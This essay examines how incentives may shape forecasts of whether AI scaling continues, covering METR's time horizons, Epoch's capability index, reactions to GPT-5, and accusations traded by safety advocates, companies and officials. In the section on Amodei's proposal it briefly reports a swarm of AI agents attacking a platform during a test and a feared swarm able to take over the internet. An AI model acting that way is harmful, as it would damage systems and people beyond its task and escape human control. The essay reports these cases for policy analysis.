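# Incentives of AI safety advocates and their critics in the debate over whether AI scaling continues

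## The scaling dispute, the groups in it and how an incentive can shape a forecast

The scaling dispute is about whether artificial intelligence will keep improving through scaling, which means training models with more data and computing power. Most recent progress has come from scaling. Lately it has included letting models reason longer before each answer and using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. People who expect a wall, or plateau, think more scaling will bring little or no gain in ability. The dispute matters for policy because many people who warn of an AI catastrophe also expect very capable AI soon, and if they are wrong about that, strict rules look less urgent.

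Critics of AI safety advocates accuse them of predicting fast progress because alarm brings money, staff and influence. The advocates' defenders accuse their opponents of declaring a plateau because doing so weakens the case for regulation. Others think incentives explain little and that people mostly disagree about the evidence. Choosing among these views takes some knowledge of the evidence available at each date and of what a biased forecaster would have done with it.

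Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability are called timelines, and "short" timelines put it within a few years. A forecaster usually spreads probability over many years and then has to reduce it to one date. The median is the date by which the event is 50% likely, and the mode is the single most likely date. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the other 47% over later decades and "never". Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030, because the running total first passes 50% in that year. If she writes a scenario set in 2027 and the event doesn't happen that year, this counts against her forecast much less than readers may suppose, since she gave 2027 only a 20% chance.

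### Two yardsticks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most-watched measure of progress, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its chance of success, which falls from near certainty on short tasks to near zero on long ones. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work on its own. The AI usually finishes several times faster than the human did.

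GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and seventeen minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a figure of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published a new version of its tests, with longer tasks, on November 20, 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can manage tasks of about a human work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Until mid-2024, it doubled every seven months.

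The exact values are much less reliable than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for unreliable human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

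A 50% success rate can combine very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can't hand over a job to a model that unreliable. The human testers also start each task without prior context, as a new contractor would, so an experienced employee might need far less time.

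The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from scores on many benchmarks. A single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they score near full marks. To address this, Epoch uses overlapping results to estimate how hard each benchmark is, then places every model on one scale. The numbers are arbitrary (Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), but the differences between them are meaningful. Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. If that still holds, the 24 points gained since GPT-5 equal nearly five doublings, or a horizon of about 60 hours, in the same range as METR's work week.

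The ECI also has weaknesses, since developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks and scores change slightly as Epoch adds data. Epoch finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. But it cautions that the speed-up is clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

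In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) makes this point much more strongly. He compared horizons inferred from the ECI with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company is little evidence about the long-run rate. The gap between the inferred and internal horizons is harder to dismiss, and it means that neither yardstick should be read as a measure of how much of a real job an AI can do.

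### From the plateau reports of 2024 to late 2026

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains had levelled off from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model yet and was expensive to run, but it trailed OpenAI's smaller reasoning models on hard mathematics and coding. Anyone who had expected progress to come from larger pretraining runs alone had good reason to reconsider.

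The reasoning models, however, were evidence that scaling was continuing. OpenAI released the first in September 2024 and announced a second in December, with large gains on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. So by early 2025 one form of scaling looked weak while another was progressing quickly, and people could cite either to support their side.

When GPT-5 was released in August 2025, headlines described a slowdown in AI progress, and officials in Washington soon took up the claim. New Scientist wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article published that month in the newsletter Obsolete, attributed much of this to benchmarks on which scores were already high. On one coding benchmark, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%, so GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's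 67-point gain. People were also comparing GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

METR's time horizons allow a fairer comparison. They rose from nine seconds for GPT-3 to five minutes for GPT-4, a factor of about 33 in 34 months, and then by a factor of about 27 in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete conceded that this might be a relative slowdown, but the second interval was shorter, and the doubling time actually fell from 6.7 months to 6.1. GPT-5's launch was disappointing as a product launch, but it is weak evidence that scaling has hit a wall.

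The pessimism lasted into the autumn of 2025. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October people found AI agents too unreliable to use, and much of the industry was discussing which missing ingredient, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, was holding them back. In November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and over the following weeks programmers began giving it whole projects. As far as Wiblin can tell, more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had lowered the error rate enough for this, without anyone supplying the missing ingredients.

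A steady trend can feel like a sudden jump. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a fifty-step task without a mistake about 36% of the time, but at 99.5% per step it will do so about 78% of the time. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *November Inflection* (2026), described models that improve a little and cross "an invisible capability line". Real progress can also go unnoticed when a model is still just short of such a line.

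Pretraining then regained some of its importance. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos made about six months' worth of progress in three months on the company's own version of the ECI. Wiblin's preferred explanation is a much larger pretraining run, perhaps five times the size of the previous generation's, though that figure comes only from industry talk. Progress returned to its earlier rate with the next release. In its September *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI credited "big bets" on pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, and reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3.

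AI lags on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models do rate "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from clearly below it a year ago. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The claim that scaling was about to stop has failed, but there is much better support for the claim that success on checkable tasks overstates what AI can do in a messy job.

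### Who takes part

Safety advocates are people and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from AI. Opponents often call them "doomers". They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* described a very fast takeoff. Opponents of regulation are officials, investors and campaign groups who resist rules based on catastrophic risk. They include David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser when GPT-5 came out.

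Capability sceptics doubt that current methods lead to human-level AI, but they disagree about policy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for regulation, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has opposed rules aimed at catastrophic risk. Present-harms critics, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, think talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. They tend to doubt the grander claims about AI and want more regulation. Belief in a plateau is therefore separate from dislike of regulation, and anyone who argues that the dislike produces the belief has to explain why some people hold only one of them.

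Anthropic is hard to place in any such list. It sells AI models, and by Wiblin's figures its sales were running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, but it is also among the most vocal about AI's dangers. Its announcements that its models are speeding up its own research are both a warning and good news for its investors. Outsiders can't fully check these claims. METR studied the question in November and suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the published report was heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic withheld the most telling evidence.

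### Four routes from incentive to forecast

An "incentive" can be a stake in whether a claim is believed or a stake in whether it is true. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her beams are rotten has a stake in belief, because he gets the repair job if she believes him, whether or not there is any rot. The homeowner has a stake in the truth, because if she sends him away, she saves money only if the beams are sound. A company building data centres for the AI of 2030 has a large stake in the truth about scaling. A charity raising money on the danger of AI, or a lobbyist telling legislators that the danger has passed, has a stake in belief. One organisation can have both kinds of stake, and they can conflict. For example, an investor may need scaling to continue and still prefer that legislators think it has stopped.

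People with a stake in whether others believe a forecast have a reason to persuade them, while people with a stake in whether it is true have a reason to find out, though that stake can also lead to wishful thinking. Either kind of stake can influence a forecast in at least four ways, which are easiest to tell apart by asking how the forecaster would respond to unwelcome evidence.

An unbiased forecaster should multiply her odds by the strength of the evidence. If she thinks scaling is 80% likely to continue, her odds are 4 to 1. If she then sees evidence that is three times as likely if scaling stalls as if it continues, her odds should fall to 4 to 3, or 57%.

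A forecaster who exaggerates deliberately makes that calculation in private but publishes a different number, and changes the public number only if keeping it becomes embarrassing. The forecaster still bets, saves and plans a career based on the private number, so the best sign of deliberate exaggeration is a mismatch between those choices and the public forecast.

A forecaster engaged in motivated reasoning is sincere but looks much harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence. They might divide their odds by only 1.2 when the evidence warrants dividing them by three, so an estimate of 80% falls to 77%. One small revision doesn't prove motivated reasoning. The sign of it is a pattern over time of taking good news at full value and explaining away bad news.

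Selection can produce disagreement between groups even when everyone reasons correctly. People who already expect fast progress are more likely to join a safety organisation, and people who expect a plateau are more likely to find work or an audience elsewhere. Even if each person updates correctly, from 80% to 57% or from 20% to 8%, the groups still disagree. If people who change their minds also leave, a group's average view can stay almost fixed even though its past and present members have changed their views a good deal.

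Amplification affects which forecasts the public hears. Forecasters may be honest and hold varied views, but editors, donors and social media pass on the most striking claims. If this is happening, we would expect forecasters to revise their claims, the revisions to get less notice than the originals, and the best-known forecasts to be more extreme than the typical one.

This assumes that people agreed on how strong the evidence was, and often they didn't. A safety advocate whose view barely changed after GPT-5 may have been protecting a belief, or may have concluded from METR's figures that the model was on trend. A sceptic whose view barely changed after Opus 4.5 might likewise have thought that coding was a special case. Telling bias from a fair reading takes more than one episode, because we also need to see how the same person responded to news of about the same strength that pointed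 the other way.

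## The case that safety advocates gain from predicting continued scaling

Critics suspected AI safety advocates of self-interest well before anyone argued about a plateau. The best-known early version of the accusation is Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to figures from The Information cited by TIME. His essay borrows the economic idea of "Baptists and bootleggers".

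The name "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and their support gave legislators a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. The two groups didn't have to cooperate. A sincere campaign can therefore produce a law that mostly benefits people who don't care about the cause.

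In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who truly believe AI may wipe out humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks bootleggers usually win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but those banks are now much larger.

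He then argues that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them to worry about AI. "They are paid to be doomers," he writes, and advises readers to treat their statements accordingly. He suspects that vanity motivates people who warn about AI while building it, since calling their own work dangerous also makes it sound important.

Andreessen's point about salaries is weaker than he suggests. Being paid gives someone a stake in whether others believe a claim, but it doesn't show whether the pay changed the claim. Hospitals pay oncologists to treat cancer, and nobody concludes that cancer is exaggerated. In marginal notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the scholar Alan Jacobs followed one of the links offered as evidence of people paid to attack AI and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits along with some causes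 for concern. Andreessen himself grants that questioning motives isn't enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

He also expected AI to keep improving, and very quickly, if governments allowed it. He disagreed with safety advocates about whether powerful AI would be dangerous, and his argument didn't require him to deny that it was coming. The accusation that safety advocates exaggerate the speed of progress came later, and it needs a separate explanation of why exaggerating speed in particular would benefit them.

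### Donors and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused philanthropists of funding a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He said the money came from billionaires in effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry about human extinction. As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm.

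Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication scholar who writes the newsletter AI Panic. In *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business*, Weiss-Blatt (2023) accused the makers of a popular presentation of scaring people with "monstrous AI" and dubious survey figures while distracting them from real issues. Later that year, she reviewed what she called the year of AI panic in Techdirt's *2023*. Using public grant records, she found that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014, not counting work on nearer problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs. Most of it came from Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

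By the time Sacks took up Weiss-Blatt's work, her total had passed $1 billion and her map of the field included hundreds of groups. She concluded that this was "a top down" movement with no real grassroots. Her argument is strongest as a point about independence. A legislator who hears the same warning from twenty organisations may think twenty groups of experts have each studied the matter. If one foundation pays for most of them, their warnings are much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones would be. But common funding doesn't show that the foundation bought the opinion, because it may have looked for people who already held it.

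Sacks's claim about public opinion is weaker. China and the United States differ in many ways that could affect how people feel about AI. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks also told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that optimism was lower in Western countries generally, and it would be odd if a few American donors were responsible for all of that. If donors had paid for the public's fears, people should share the donors' fear of extinction, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses instead.

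A post by Weiss-Blatt, listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, describes a study that similarly found doomsday warnings neither worried the public nor moved people to act. The money seems to have caused little public alarm, but it may still have influenced legislators and potential recruits, who are fewer and easier to reach.

### Why a near danger would pay

Critics seldom explain why a forecast of fast progress should attract more donations than a forecast of slow progress. Suppose a donor has $1 million to spend on making AI safer and wants to spend it about five years before the danger arrives. If she expects the danger in thirty years, she can invest the money at 5% a year and give away $3.4 million in 2051, when researchers will know far more about the systems they have to make safe. If she expects it in five years, she has to give now. A charity that needs to pay its staff this year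 is much better off if she believes the shorter forecast.

Recruits face a similar choice. A graduate who expects human-level AI by 2031 has to start soon for her work to make any difference, while one who expects a plateau can take an ordinary job and come back to AI safety later if it turns out to matter.

Legislators are busy and put off whatever can wait, but a warning of near danger can get a quick response from them. On September 7, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), dozens of members of Congress were calling for action within days. A warning about 2060 probably would not have drawn the same response.

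Money, recruits and access also reinforce one another. Donations pay for staff, staff brief legislators, and a foundation is more likely to renew a grant to a group whose experts have just testified before Congress. If scaling plateaued, donors could wait, graduates would find other careers, and legislators would move on, while the group still had salaries and rent to pay. Its staff would therefore have a strong motive to explain away signs of a slowdown, even if they only published numbers they believed.

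The incentive to predict near-term danger has a limit, though. If everyone expected the danger to arrive next spring, there would be little reason to fund a five-year research programme or train new researchers. The most profitable forecast puts the danger close enough to be urgent but far enough away for a grant to be useful. A cynic would therefore expect advocates to keep moving the predicted date so that it stays a few years ahead.

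Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, comes close to making this charge, but he doesn't claim that anyone set a date and then moved it. He opens with an account of AI anxiety that sounds like September 2026, then reveals that it describes March 2023, when an open letter called for an immediate moratorium on developing more powerful AI. Andreessen made a related complaint in 2023, asking what observation would ever falsify the belief that AI will kill everyone. Some recent warnings are easier to check, at least in part. If nothing like Coxon's catastrophe is in sight in 2031, the colleagues whose beliefs he described will have something to explain, although he said only that they thought it *could* happen.

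Moving a forecast to a later date isn't in itself a sign of bad faith. The forecaster in the earlier example gives 2027 a 20% chance and has a median of 2030. If nothing happens in 2027, she has to rescale the remaining 80% to 100%, so the 33% she gave to the years from 2028 to 2030 becomes 41%. Her median then falls after 2030, although she has learned only that 2027 passed without the event. Someone protecting a budget would instead move the date and keep the same confidence in it.

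The best evidence for the charge against nonprofits would be private messages in which their staff gave much longer timelines than they published. Grant records could also support the charge if they showed that funders tended to drop groups after they lengthened their timelines and keep similar groups that didn't, because funders would then be rewarding alarm. Showing that well-funded groups have short timelines wouldn't be enough, since donors who expect powerful AI soon will naturally fund people who agree with them.

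### What insiders concede

*Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers* (Agarwalla, 2023) describes these pressures. Agarwalla sympathises with the cause and has run career support for people entering "longtermist" work, which aims to protect humanity's long-run future and in practice often means AI safety. The jobs pay very well by nonprofit standards, and some junior roles pay within 30% of what a company would offer. A handful of funders supply nearly all the money, and Agarwalla thinks people defer to them too much. The post quotes William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, warning that people are "incentivised to believe whatever will help them get funding".

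The social pressures may matter as much as the money. Agarwalla observes that people who agree with the prevailing view face less scrutiny than people who challenge it, so agreeing is easier even when the reasons are poor. The movement's most influential organisations had spent years raising the prestige of AI safety careers. These careers also brought travel, shared offices and introductions to leaders and large donors. A few local group organisers reported, at first or second hand, that they felt funders were pushing them to recruit more longtermists. Agarwalla adds that these impressions may not reflect what the funders intended.

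This is one person's account from 2023, and it concerns which careers people choose rather than when they expect human-level AI. It is weak evidence that advocates publish forecasts they privately reject, but it helps explain how a community could be more confident in a forecast than the evidence warrants. A newcomer whose friends, employer and funder all expect powerful AI soon will hear few good arguments against that view, and may suffer socially for making one.

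In reply to Agarwalla, Ryan Carey pointed out that salaries are higher at companies advancing AI than at other organisations, so a safety researcher who cared mainly about money would leave the nonprofits. Another commenter, Nick Laing, found this pay gap the most worrying incentive. He wanted data comparing estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe from safety researchers at AI companies and at independent groups.

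Researchers could make the same comparison for timelines, but they would learn more by following individuals as they change jobs. A gap between the two groups might only mean that people with different views apply to different employers. If people regularly changed their forecasts after changing employers, and always towards the view that suited the new employer, self-selection couldn't explain it.

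### The companies and the autumn of 2026

Coxon's resignation set off a new round of accusations, this time mainly against AI companies. Ough describes how the researcher Parker Thayer examined the first minutes after Coxon's post and found that well-known "doomers" had helped spread it. Thayer took this to be the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called it a "psy op". Gary Marcus thinks fears of extinction by 2030 are absurd, but he defended Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He said that critics had spread falsehoods about Coxon's career and had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

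Thayer's finding about the first few minutes is weak evidence of a plot. People who fear extinction will quickly share a post about it whether or not anyone asks them to. Messages or payments from before the resignation would be much stronger evidence.

His point about investors is more serious. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, finance many safety organisations and have invested in Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in April on the complaint that safety campaigners promote regulation that will favour the company. If the groups these donors fund lobby for rules that Anthropic can meet more cheaply than its rivals can, the lobbying may raise the value of the donors' shares. In Andreessen's terms, they would be both Baptists and bootleggers. According to Ough, the two men would reply that they invested to help steer a more careful alternative to OpenAI.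 Anthropic says that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

Anthropic's chief executive then gave critics more to criticize. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

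Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded favourably, and so did Musk, a few days after his remark about a psy op. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain).

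More such accusations followed within days. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists three motives that critics attribute to the companies: advertising their products, distracting people from present harms, and capturing regulation. Alexander thinks the accusations are all false. The three motives depend on scaling in very different ways, so they need to be considered separately.

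Of the benefits to safety advocates, advertising depends most on the prediction that scaling will continue. Serazio argues that a company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation has to be selling an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. When Amodei's essay came out, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Nobody would value it on that basis without expecting its models to get much better. If the warnings are advertising, Anthropic also needs the progress they advertise to be real, because customers soon notice whether a model can do their work, and belief alone won't sustain the business for long.

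Most people who make this charge don't accuse anyone of lying. Serazio thinks the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that both Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Seymour calls their warnings "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

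Put this way, the charge is about effects, and an experiment could test it. Researchers could show one group of business customers a warning about extinction and another an ordinary product description, then compare what each group would pay. To show a motive as well, critics would need internal documents in which a company planned or timed its warnings to attract buyers. The coming share sale isn't enough to show a motive, because in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI risk to 2016, long before Anthropic existed.

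The distraction charge is most common among people who want more regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. The tobacco companies cast doubt on a real harm, and in his view AI companies draw attention away from real harms by raising many possible future ones. Marcus likewise thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's existing harms worse.

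The charge that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms hardly depends on predictions of continued scaling. A near catastrophe makes a better headline than a distant one, but a company that wanted journalists to stop writing about biased software could use either. Lobbying records would be the best place to look for confirmation, and a company that publicly warned of extinction while quietly fighting bills on privacy or discrimination would fit the charge well. Critics would also have to show that attention to present harms falls when attention to extinction rises. It may not, because people who become frightened of AI for one reason may start to take an interest in its other risks.

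The most direct charge against Amodei's proposals is regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but says every one of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The government would require other companies to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares, and expects him to revise the proposals if they get in the company's way.

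A company could want a law that keeps small companies out even if scaling had stopped, and perhaps more so. While models improve quickly, the leader can keep its customers by staying ahead. Once they stop improving, competitors catch up, and such a law becomes much more valuable to the leader. An agreed slowdown could also save the leading companies a lot of money. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. So a company seeking regulatory capture has no particular reason to exaggerate the speed of progress. It only has to persuade legislators that the models are dangerous, and today's models may already be dangerous enough for that.

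The way to test for capture is to see how a company responds to rules it didn't design. Karpf mentions an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do far more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. The charge of capture would be stronger if Anthropic supported audits but fought liability, and weaker if it backed rules that cost it more than they cost its smaller rivals.

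Karpf also worries about the independence of evaluators who would work inside the companies. He expects that if they earn far less than the company employees they work beside, they will end up applying for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from Anthropic's backers. He cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei names, isn't meaningfully independent of Anthropic. This concern bears on the evidence for scaling because METR also produces the time-horizon figures. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill might well be too lenient about its safety practices, but that doesn't show that METR has inflated the trend in its measurements. ErnestScribbler's outside reanalysis left that trend almost unchanged. To show that the trend is wrong, critics would need to time people on new tasks, run the same models on those tasks,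 and find much slower progress.

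## The case that their opponents gain from declaring a wall

Safety advocates, in turn, accuse officials and investors who dislike regulation of seizing on a disappointing product in August 2025 to declare that powerful AI wasn't coming soon.

A belief that AI scaling has hit a wall would help opponents of regulation. They would only have to show that there is plenty of time before powerful AI arrives, not that it will be safe.

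A forecast of slow progress also makes chip exports look safer. A chip that an American company sells to China in 2025 will probably be out of date by about 2030. The chip may help China build human-level AI if that arrives before then, but if it arrives in 2045, the chip will be useless by then and the American company will have had the revenue.

### GPT-5 and the "Goldilocks" post

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The company withdrew its older models without warning, and the software that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers a question, called the router, malfunctioned. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things" in the launch.

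Two days later David Sacks posted about 600 words on X. People who accuse him of declaring a wall tend to quote one sentence, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." But most of the post, which the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, is about competition between AI companies. Sacks wrote that doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He thought the opposite was happening, with the best models getting similar scores, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and different models becoming good at different things.

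He didn't claim that scaling had stopped. He saw "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and thought it worth celebrating, but he added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He was pleased that five American companies were competing closely. His idea of an AI dystopia was a single powerful company working closely with the government, and close competition made that less likely. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* also took his main point to be that no single model would dominate.

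Parts of the post do sound sceptical about AI's capabilities, but they are mostly about what models could do in August 2025. Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero" when it came to setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check the results. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Someone could accept all of these remarks and still expect the next models to be much better.

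Sacks's conclusion was too strong even for the claim he did make. A rapid take-off requires AI that can do much of the work of AI research, and the scenario *AI 2027* didn't expect that until 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives a rapid take-off a 60% chance of ever happening, including a 3% chance that it happens before September 2025. When September arrives without one, she should lower her estimate to 57/97, or about 59%. The close competition between companies might justify a slightly larger cut, because a company whose AI was already speeding up its research should have started to pull ahead, but the competition couldn't show that a forecast about 2027 was wrong.

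Cowen, who liked GPT-5, agreed with Sacks that it counted against the more extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian". So someone could reach Sacks's conclusion without being disappointed in the model or believing in a wall.

### "Effectively proven wrong"

Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further than Sacks, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

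Whether this was reasonable depends on what he meant by "imminent", which he didn't explain. If he meant within a few months, GPT-5 was decent evidence, since a company on the verge of AGI would probably have had something more impressive to release. If he meant within five or ten years, a single release could prove very little. Even Gary Marcus was suggesting eight to fifteen years around then, which is soon enough that a government might want to prepare.

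GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim quoted Rohan Pandey, who had worked on the model at OpenAI. Pandey said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used roughly 100 times as much computing power in pretraining as the model before, and that GPT-5 had not. GPT-5's performance is therefore weak evidence about what another increase of that size would have done.

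Marcus disputed this. He said that GPT-5 was surely larger than GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had decided against building a much larger model, that decision suggested diminishing returns. This is a fair point, because a company that expected huge gains from a larger model would have wanted to build one. But Altman attributed the decision to a shortage of chips. He said OpenAI could have made a giant model but couldn't have served it to everyone who wanted it, so it made one that was cheaper to run. Both explanations fit what OpenAI did in August 2025, but the larger pretraining runs of 2026 make Altman's look more likely.

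The most detailed reply came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long and widely read newsletter on AI. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he compared the reaction to GPT-5 with the panic of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model called r1. People then concluded, wrongly in his view, that China had caught up. He thought similar accidents of timing and presentation were now making people underrate GPT-5. OpenAI had released several models under one name, and many people were judging the quick default version. He thought the slower "Thinking" and "Pro" versions were the best available of their kind. He also noted that the stock market had barely reacted to the supposed failure.

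Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, compared GPT-5 with older models and also cited METR's time horizons. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software bugs, and GPT-5 solved 65%. Lovely worried that Washington was getting the wrong idea. He quoted Dave Kasten, a safety advocate, who said that many people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Hashim had the same worry about Sacks. In Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, he wrote that the worst result of the launch might be "people like Sacks having a false sense of security".

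All of these writers wanted the government to prepare for powerful AI, so they too had an interest in how officials understood GPT-5, but they didn't simply praise it. Hashim first called the model a "surprisingly incremental release" and changed his mind when he considered how little OpenAI had scaled it up. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* said that GPT-5 was "not a step-change improvement" over recent models and that nobody should have expected one. Readers could also check the central claim against METR's published time horizons without trusting anyone's motives.

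### Policies that came before GPT-5

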